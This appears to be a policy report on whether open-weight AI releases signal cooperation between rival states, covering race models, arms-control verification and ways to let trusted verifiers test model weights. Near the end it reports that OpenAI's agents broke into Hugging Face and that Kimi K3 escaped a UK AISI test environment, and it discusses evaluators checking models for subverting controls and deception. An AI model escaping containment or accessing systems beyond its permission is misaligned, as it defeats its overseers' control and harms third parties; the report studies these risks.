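| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

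If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost for a state that has threatened war, because it recovers part of the expense if it fights.

Quek tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about an invented country that threatened war over territory. He varied how much the threat cost the country. A high cost made the threat more believable under all four mechanisms, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible.

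Those participants were judging threats, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can only hope to reassure. Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than making a credible threat, because a state that really intends to fight loses nothing by publicly promising to. Most acts that would reassure a rival, such as giving up weapons, leave even a peaceful state more exposed, so peaceful states often avoid them too.

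### Open release and the four mechanisms

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, but it has made no commitment about its next model. Alibaba, for example, has switched back and forth between open and closed flagship models.

A public promise to release every flagship model for several years would bind a company more tightly, provided someone would punish the company for breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that governments could rely on this kind of punishment, because they suspect voters would not mind much if their leaders broke a promise to an adversary.

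The sunk cost of publishing a model is that the developer permanently gives up exclusive use of it. The money spent on training does not signal cooperation, because developers spend it on closed models too. Patell and Guest object that an aggressive state would also accept sunk costs. Such a state wants its rivals to leave it alone until it is strong enough to exploit them, and it may gain even more from that than a peaceful state would.

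The same objection applies to instalment costs. After a release, the developer keeps losing business to other hosts and may be blamed when someone misuses the model, but it bears these costs whatever it does next. CSET's case study of language models includes an example in which withholding a model, rather than releasing it, was the costly act. Anthropic delayed its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, giving up an early lead to avoid encouraging a race.

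Open release is best described as a reducible cost, because the developer loses some revenue at first and later earns part of it back through its reputation and paid services. But this would show cooperation only if the developer had to cooperate to recover the money, and Z.ai's customers will pay for its services whether or not China keeps to an AI agreement. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a state deposits assets and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. An AI company could similarly pay a deposit and get it back only after letting a foreign institute test each new flagship model.

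CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A rival government might therefore read a business decision by Moonshot as a message from Beijing.

### How far a release should change a rival's mind

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Imagine that a government gives a foreign developer an even chance of being cooperative or purely competitive. Cooperative developers publish their models 90 per cent of the time and competitive ones 80 per cent. If the developer publishes, the chance that it is cooperative becomes

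(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The release has raised the government's estimate by only three percentage points. What matters is the ratio of the two rates, 0.9/0.8, which is close to 1. Even if cooperative developers always published, the estimate would rise only to 56 per cent. The signal becomes informative if competitive developers seldom publish:

| Competitive developers publish | Chance that a developer that publishes is cooperative |
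|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 53% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |

One business strategy can explain ten releases in a row, so the releases are not independent evidence. If they were, they would raise the estimate to 76 per cent.

A release can also make a developer seem less likely to be cooperative, because a cooperative developer might withhold a model for fear of misuse. If cooperative developers published only 60 per cent of the time and competitive ones still published 80 per cent, a release would lower the estimated probability that the developer is cooperative to 43 per cent.

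To send a stronger signal, a developer would have to do something that a purely competitive one would avoid. It could publish its training data, which would help competitors, or let a rival country's institute test a model and delay its release. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights was weaker evidence, because subscribers could already pay to use the model, so a purely competitive company might have accepted the same delay.

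### Commercial reasons to publish

Developers' accounts suggest that a company with no interest in international cooperation may still have good reasons to publish its weights. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, a November 2025 interview, Z.ai's product director Zixuan Li said it was hard to become known in the United States "because people just don't accept your API". American customers wanted their data stored in the US, and publishing the weights would let them run the model on their own chips or through an American host.

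Z.ai had kept its flagship closed in 2024. Li said the company changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous for publishing R1 and still earned money from related services. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said. He added that Chinese business customers paid attention to a company's reputation abroad. He named contributing to research as the top priority, which may be sincere, but the commercial reasons would be enough to explain the change.

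Publishing its models costs Z.ai some business. Customers often ask why they should pay for its service when they can run the same model themselves, and the company responds by offering faster output, extra tools and a subscription for programmers. ByteDance, which Li believes dominates the Chinese market for hosted models, keeps its Doubao models closed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese media reports of a dispute inside Alibaba, in which engineers wanted to release all the weights and managers cared more about revenue from hosted access. A company's market position may therefore explain its openness better than its attitude to foreign governments does.

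Cheung and Wang find similar self-interest in Beijing's support for open models. Open models help China make up for a shortage of computing power, and Chinese chipmakers can optimise their chips for them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. A senior Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. If the engineer is right, Beijing gives up little by allowing the releases, so a rival can infer little about its intent from them.

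China's position also matters because it may change. Yoder observes that rising states have reason to cooperate while they are weak, even if they plan to act differently later. Similarly, a developer that publishes its model weights while it is behind might stop once it leads.

### When states reveal military capabilities

Military planners face a similar choice about secret weapons. A state that reveals one may deter or impress its rival, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and the rival may be unable to respond.

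*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) uses Cold War cases to illustrate the choice between revealing and hiding an intelligence capability. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio. The ability was useful but not unique, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for Moscow. In the 1960s, by contrast, the US hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, because the Soviets could have made them quieter. A spy ring exposed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the US took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

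By these tests, Kimi K3's general ability was easy to reveal, because American companies had stronger models and knowing how good K3 was did not help anyone disable it. A secret collection of software flaws is more like the submarine tracking, since it loses its value once the software's owners fix the flaws. On Green and Long's account, we should therefore expect open releases of general models and secrecy about unusual offensive skills. Developers behaved roughly this way in autumn 2026, but safety and commercial concerns could also explain that.

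The list of security flaws that Z.ai published when it announced GLM-5.3 may be better evidence of its intentions than the model's weights. Someone planning to attack the affected projects would have kept the flaws secret. But Z.ai may know of other flaws it didn't publish, and the list was also good publicity.

Publishing weights does much more than reveal a capability. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. Washington apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Moscow learn that they worked but misleading it about how. A hosted model allows something similar, because a rival can see what it does without getting the weights. A state that only wanted to impress its rivals would therefore not need to publish them. Publication suggests that the developer wants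 people to use the model, which is what Li said about Z.ai.

States also reveal weapons to make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures that provoke spending on countermeasures because the rival only partly understands the capability. A rival can study an open-weight model thoroughly, but it might still overspend if it assumed that the developer had a much better one in private.

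### Washington and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. American technology shares fell sharply a week later, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. R1's ability was real, and anyone with the hardware could check it. But many people wrongly took DeepSeek's partial cost figure for V3, the model on which it built R1, as the full cost of matching American companies.

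The US government made little use of R1's openness in its official response, since the Commerce Department withheld its own institute's test results. Cheung and Wang recount that a rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect, and had not replaced it by August 2026. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then endorsed open models. The government thus treated R1 mainly as a competitor's success that American companies should match.

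### Washington and Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote the next day that he was surprised Beijing still allowed open releases of such capable models, according to Cheung and Wang. That same day Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI, The Wire China (2026) reported.

The White House soon accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) adds that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions and that the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese companies' use of the chips. Trump threatened to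 block American access to Chinese models, and Beijing called the accusations baseless, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

All of this happened before Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, so officials could not have based their views on the weights. The weights could not have settled the accusations either, because they contain no record of the chips used for training and give only weak evidence of distillation. The claim about the chips was still unresolved at the end of July, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026).

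The alarm about capability was partly justified. K3 had briefly led a ranking for front-end coding, but on 23 July the British and American institutes reported that it was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. People who took the coding result as evidence of general parity were wrong.

Americans disagreed about what the release of K3 meant, but none of the three responses described here treated it as an offer to cooperate. On 22 July, 179 startups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban on foreign open models, which they saw as useful competition. David Sacks, the White House's former AI policy chief, wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop". Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* interprets Chinese releases as a contest over whose models the world builds on, and notes that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from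 Hugging Face over the past year.

ChinaTechNews warned that a crackdown could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. The accusations alone did not stop the talks, and the two governments apparently still agreed on an incident channel by October.

### China and gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote shortly after R1's release that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He promoted gpt-oss as an American alternative based on democratic values, which gave Beijing more reason to see the release as competition than as reassurance. CSET had warned in 2023 that American talk of democratic AI could cause a rift even with partners who did not share those principles.

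There is little direct evidence of how Chinese officials interpreted gpt-oss, but Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese reactions to the earlier system AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, although it was a private company based in London. Someone who reasoned the same way about gpt-oss would see a government's strategy in OpenAI's decision to release it, just as some people in Washington see Beijing's strategy in Moonshot's releases.

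Chinese legal scholars quoted by Cheung and Wang worry that a foreign company can cut off access to a closed model at any time. Published weights remove that danger, so a Chinese ministry could depend on gpt-oss more safely than on ChatGPT. The ministry would still learn little from the release about what OpenAI or the US government planned to do next.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was also not a good guide to what the company could do. Two days after publishing it, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, but kept its weights private. Either a cooperative company worried about misuse or a competitive one protecting its best product might have withheld them.

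## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes agreement easier

A government can measure a released model's capabilities even if it learns little from the release about the developer's intentions. The usual argument for allowing such measurements is that secrecy encourages worst-case estimates. If each side overestimates the other, both may race harder and take more risks than the facts justify, and neither will want to accept a limit while it thinks it is behind.

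### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to persuade the United States to give up the race, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

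Emery-Xu and his co-authors think that Moscow might have prevented this race by credibly revealing what it had. The figures only partly support this. The US had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning the truth. The false estimate may have started the build-up, but the US kept building after the estimate was corrected. Something similar happened with the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, yet the American project went on taking risks after Germany's defeat had become likely.

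A correction therefore has to come early. The British and American tests that undercut the alarm over Kimi K3 appeared within a week of the model's announcement.

Accurate information can also speed up a race. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, partly because Washington underestimated Soviet progress. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 correctly showed that the two countries were close in ability. Eisenhower changed his mind, and the first American satellite went up four months after Sputnik.

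### A race in which information adds danger

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use a simple mathematical model to argue that teams building AI may be safer if they know less about one another. Each team's capability *x* is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

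A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The results below are for two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, or ε/2. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains *s*ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the added danger in those wins lowers its expected value by ε/2. Since *s* is never more than 1, the gain never exceeds the loss. Both teams choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

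If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team always wins. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the average risk is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, the gap between them, Δ, decides the outcome. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard gives up if

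*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*, so it takes more risk when the gap is small. Averaged over all possible gaps, its safety is 7/12 and the risk of disaster is 5/12, or 42 per cent. Telling the teams each other's capability has therefore raised the risk from 33 per cent.

The order can change with other values of enmity and µ, as the formulas in the paper show:

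| Enmity *e* | Highest capability µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, disclosure makes the race safer. Armstrong and his co-authors note this exception, which arises when enmity is low and capability differences matter little compared with risk-taking.

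The zeros are less useful because they apply only if developers don't know their own capability. That may have been true of AI research in 2013, as the paper argues, but it does not describe a company that has just tested its own model. For open weights, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

The result depends on several assumptions. The team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams also choose their precautions separately and cannot make an agreement. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

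The model also leaves out mistakes like the missile gap. In the model, a team that cannot see its rival's capability still knows the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is, which the US Air Force did not know in 1957. The model therefore compares disclosure with well-informed uncertainty, whereas the argument for visibility is based on the harm that false beliefs cause.

### How much a small lead matters

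Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their model, two states have performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

σ(*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that CAISI uses for test scores. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, a state wins 60 per cent of the time if *m* is 2, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

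States that learn each other's capability can both relax if they are far apart, but they may cut precautions to get ahead if they are close. Cutting precautions is tempting only if slightly better performance makes victory much more likely, so the danger from disclosure depends on *m*. In the paper's main example, with high enmity (0.9), disclosure lowers the risk when *m* is below 6 and raises it when *m* is higher.

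The 2013 model corresponds to an infinite *m*. With this example's values, its formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not the states know each other's capability, so the extra danger from disclosure must shrink again when races become extremely decisive.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* rises as research nears its goal, because states can then better predict what extra effort will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US could forecast how long the work would take. If AI follows the same course, disclosure will be safer early in the race than near the end.

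In these two models, disclosure helps if it shows that rivals are far apart, or if a small lead would not decide the race. It does the most harm when bitter rivals in a fairly decisive race learn that they are close in capability.

### Publishing the weights also shares the capability

In both models, disclosure informs a rival without making it more capable. Releasing an AI system's weights can do both, because a rival can use the weights it downloads. Bostrom (2017) separates these effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thinks openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect", since it helps governments and societies prepare but might intensify a race. Openness about source code and scientific methods worries him more, because developers who share methods will probably end up closer together in the race.

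A leader in a close race may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced AI safe takes another six months after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a three-month lead could not do that work without falling behind. It would face the same problem if the safe version ran much more slowly than the unsafe one.

Bostrom wrote about code rather than weights, but a strong published model can also give a laggard a better starting point. In the 2013 model with *e* = 1, a leader with a gap of 0.8 runs a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If it published something that halved the gap, the risk would rise to 60 per cent. In a related model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The leader could help it catch up by publishing.

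Publication by the laggard avoids this problem, since the leader already has something better. But a published model sets only a lower bound on its developer's ability, so the leader learns its largest possible lead, and the actual lead may be much smaller. The leader can therefore learn that the race is close, which is the dangerous finding in a decisive race, but cannot confirm that it is far ahead.

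If the leader publishes its model's weights, the laggard learns that it is at least a certain distance behind, which ought to calm the race. But the weights may also let the laggard close much of that distance.

### Why states refuse inspections

Two states may refuse inspections even when both would benefit from knowing more about each other's capabilities. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when arms races are so expensive. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

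Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Suppose that a state considers arming in secret. In any period its effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success brings a gain *G*. The other state notices an unsuccessful effort with probability τ and always notices a successful one. *S* is the most it can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, a deal without inspections can hold only if

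[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. With the invented values λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so τ must be at least 0.44. If spies and satellites would catch only 20 per cent of attempts, the deal also needs inspectors. But if inspections thorough enough to reach 44 per cent would also reveal where to aim an attack, the inspected state will refuse them, and no deal is possible.

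Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three long conflicts over arms. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the US to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

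The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that was both hard to tell from its civilian version and widely used in the economy and the armed forces, including drones and cyber weapons. General-purpose AI seems to fit this description, since one model can write software for a bank or an army.

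Publishing weights avoids much of the trade-off. The weights reveal a great deal about one model, but they contain no data-centre layouts or lists of military projects. For the same reason, publishing them does little to help a rival detect a hidden project. Detection would still depend on spies, satellites and inspections.

Seeing more of a rival's AI project can also make it easier to sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a world in which states hold back AI progress by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They think this could be stable only if each state could see well into the others' work. But a state that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its project. Releasing weights puts the developer's data centres at less risk, but it happens too late to show what a project was doing during training.

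### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, was a more systematic form of openness. Its members, who included the United States, Russia and much of Europe, let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their entire territory. The treaty specified which cameras and other sensors the aircraft could carry and how many flights each member had to accept. Any member, including those without spy satellites, could obtain copies of the images.

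The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists Open Skies among several abandoned treaties that had stabilised East-West competition and made it more predictable. Formal obligations did not stop the US from leaving the treaty in 2020 or Russia in 2021. But while both were members, neither could choose to show the other only its least sensitive bases.

| | Open Skies Treaty | Voluntary open-weight releases |
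|---|---|---|
| What others can examine | A member's entire territory | Models that developers choose to publish |
| Who decides when | The observing state, within agreed rules | The developer |
| Reciprocity | Members can make flights and must accept them | A release creates no duty for a rival |
| Shared data | Images available to all members | The same file available to everyone |
| Stopping | Six months' notice | A developer can keep its next model closed |

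The main weaknesses of voluntary releases are that no agreement specifies which models they cover and that they are not reciprocal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models. Because the leading American companies keep their best models closed, an American institute can examine more of China's strongest models than a Chinese institute can of America's.

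Open weights share data more widely than the treaty, because countries outside any agreement get the same file as its members. But rivals can infer much less from a lack of dangerous models among a country's releases than observers could from flying over an empty airfield, because the country chooses which models to release.

### What visibility can do at each stage

Before an agreement, test results can correct exaggerated fears, but they cannot make governments want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it matters how verification is designed. Political change at home may do more to create that openness. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control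 possible.

Test results may also make governments less willing to negotiate. The K3 results gave Washington a reason to worry less about Chinese cyber capability, but CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind. An official could use that estimate to argue for a quick agreement or for a faster American programme.

Open models are more useful in negotiations over thresholds, because both sides can run the same models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. By the paper's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Negotiators could test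 both models themselves to see what the ban would have ruled out.

Negotiators would still have to rely partly on developers' figures for training compute, and the open models they test would become outdated as examples of what a given amount of compute can produce. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make future models trained at the same compute limit more capable, perhaps much more. A limit that looked safe when negotiators tested R1 might therefore allow a dangerous model a few years later. New open models would help negotiators notice this and revise the limit.

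Some bargains also require the two sides to know the gap in capability between them. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. Published AI models would let both sides estimate the gap, but each might hold back its best work to get better terms.

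Once an agreement is in force, the value of open weights depends on what the agreement restricts. If it bans the release of models with a certain capability, anyone can download a suspect model and test it. This makes τ high, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, and no inspector has to enter a foreign laboratory. Such a rule would resemble the limits on large warships between the world wars, which lasted as long as they did partly because states could check compliance from outside.

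A limit on training needs other methods. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping, outside monitored facilities, more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the chips, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to them. States would then face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, no matter how many models their companies had published.

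## Sharing weights confidentially with trusted verifiers

A government that refuses to publish a model's weights might still let a chosen party, called a trusted verifier, examine them in private. The verifier would agree to limits on what it may keep or reveal. This arrangement can cover unreleased models, and it avoids the main drawback of publication, which is that criminals get the model too.

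### The cost of publication

People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. They don't say how much the model contributed, or whether the hackers used DeepSeek's service, where the company can close their accounts, or ran their own copies, which it can't shut down.

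Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 200 companies and other organisations signed in July, concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to simulate and detect attacks, and that open models let many teams look for flaws and build safeguards. It adds that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. CrowdStrike signed the letter three months before it reported the attacks. Many of the other signatories sell chips, hosting or services for open models.

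The argument about defence only partly supports publishing the weights, since a company can give defenders a strong model without releasing it. Anthropic does this with Mythos Preview, although the organisations it selects are unlikely to include a small hospital. The argument about independent research is stronger, since the searches for hidden triggers and much of the work on censorship required the weights.

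### From a secret file to a deployed model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets three conditions for a test between rivals. The verifier must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. A hash helps with the first condition.

Let *W* be the file of weights, *r* a random string and *H* a hash function. Before testing begins, the developer gives the verifier

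*c* = *H*(*r*, *W*).

As with hashed test questions, this commits the developer to one file without revealing it.

The verifier then recomputes *c* from the file on the test machine and runs the tests, and only the agreed results leave the machine. A pass or fail is one bit, whereas Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights amount to about 22 trillion bits at 8 bits each. Even if the verifier could take away the model's written answers, at about 17 bits per token, it would need more than a trillion tokens to carry out that much data. But a rival can train its own model on far fewer tokens, so the developer would probably want the answers to stay on the machine too.

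After the model's release, the verifier has to check that the developer's servers are running *W*, which the hash from the test can't show by itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the chips hash the weights and code they are running and sign the result with a private key, so that an inspector can compare it with the earlier hash.

Without such chips, an inspector could take a random sample of requests and answers from the developer's logs and rerun them on the committed weights. If the developer had used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, an inspector who checked 300 samples would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it (0.99^300). The inspector would have to allow for rounding differences between chips, and would need some assurance that the logs were genuine.

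Any further training changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model after outside testing and before release. The verifier must then either repeat the tests or rely on a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Such records are common in ordinary software, but making them secure for AI models is an open problem.

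### Evaluators inside the developer's premises

The simplest method is to let the verifier's evaluators work at the company. This needs no new technology and little equipment beyond what the company already has. But the company must trust the evaluators not to leak its secrets, and they must trust that they are seeing the right model and that the company isn't hiding relevant records. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to give inspectors enough access to be sure of this without creating a security risk.

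Government institutes have had more limited access for some time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both institutes. For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). But testers do not need to hold the weights to run such tests, and neither institute is publicly known to hold the weights of a leading closed model.

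Tests of a nearly finished model also come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. It argues that testing the final version could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

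The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Both companies disputed parts of this account. The companies also feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. American companies with these worries about American non-profits would worry far more about Chinese inspectors.

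Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

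METR's staff apparently do not get the raw weights, since architecture is excluded and the weights would reveal much of it. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

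OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and may sample checkpoints from it. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, so at least one outside team should have something close to white-box access on OpenAI's premises. However, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

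Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but are not allowed to publish results about such models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A foreign government would therefore learn nothing from the public report about the unreleased models, which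 it can't examine in any other way.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, welcomes the programme but thinks it breaks the promise OpenAI's chief executive made in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

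No rival state is publicly known to have access of this kind. The embedded evaluators are private organisations, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. The closest case in the other direction is the British and American test of K3 four days before its weights were released, but Moonshot's customers were already using the model. The new programmes show that a company can admit outsiders on negotiated terms, but a Chinese ministry might not believe METR's report and could not rerun METR's tests.

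### A jointly controlled facility

Two rivals could instead build a small data centre that both guard, which Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it knows that nobody has tampered with the tests. The developer brings the weights and controls everything that leaves. Its guards watch the operators and their screens, search people for storage devices on the way out, and block every cable and radio signal that the two sides have not approved. Blocking radio signals may require a large metal enclosure around the room.

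Neither side has to put much trust in the other's hardware. The developer still has to trust its own guards, whom the verifier might bribe, but it already runs that risk in its own data centres. The verifier has to make sure that the developer has brought the right model, and Scher and Thiergart consider this a weakness of the method. The hash and the checks on deployed servers would have to compensate for it.

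The facility must also prevent the model from escaping. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites. A room with no internet connection would reduce the risk of both escape and theft.

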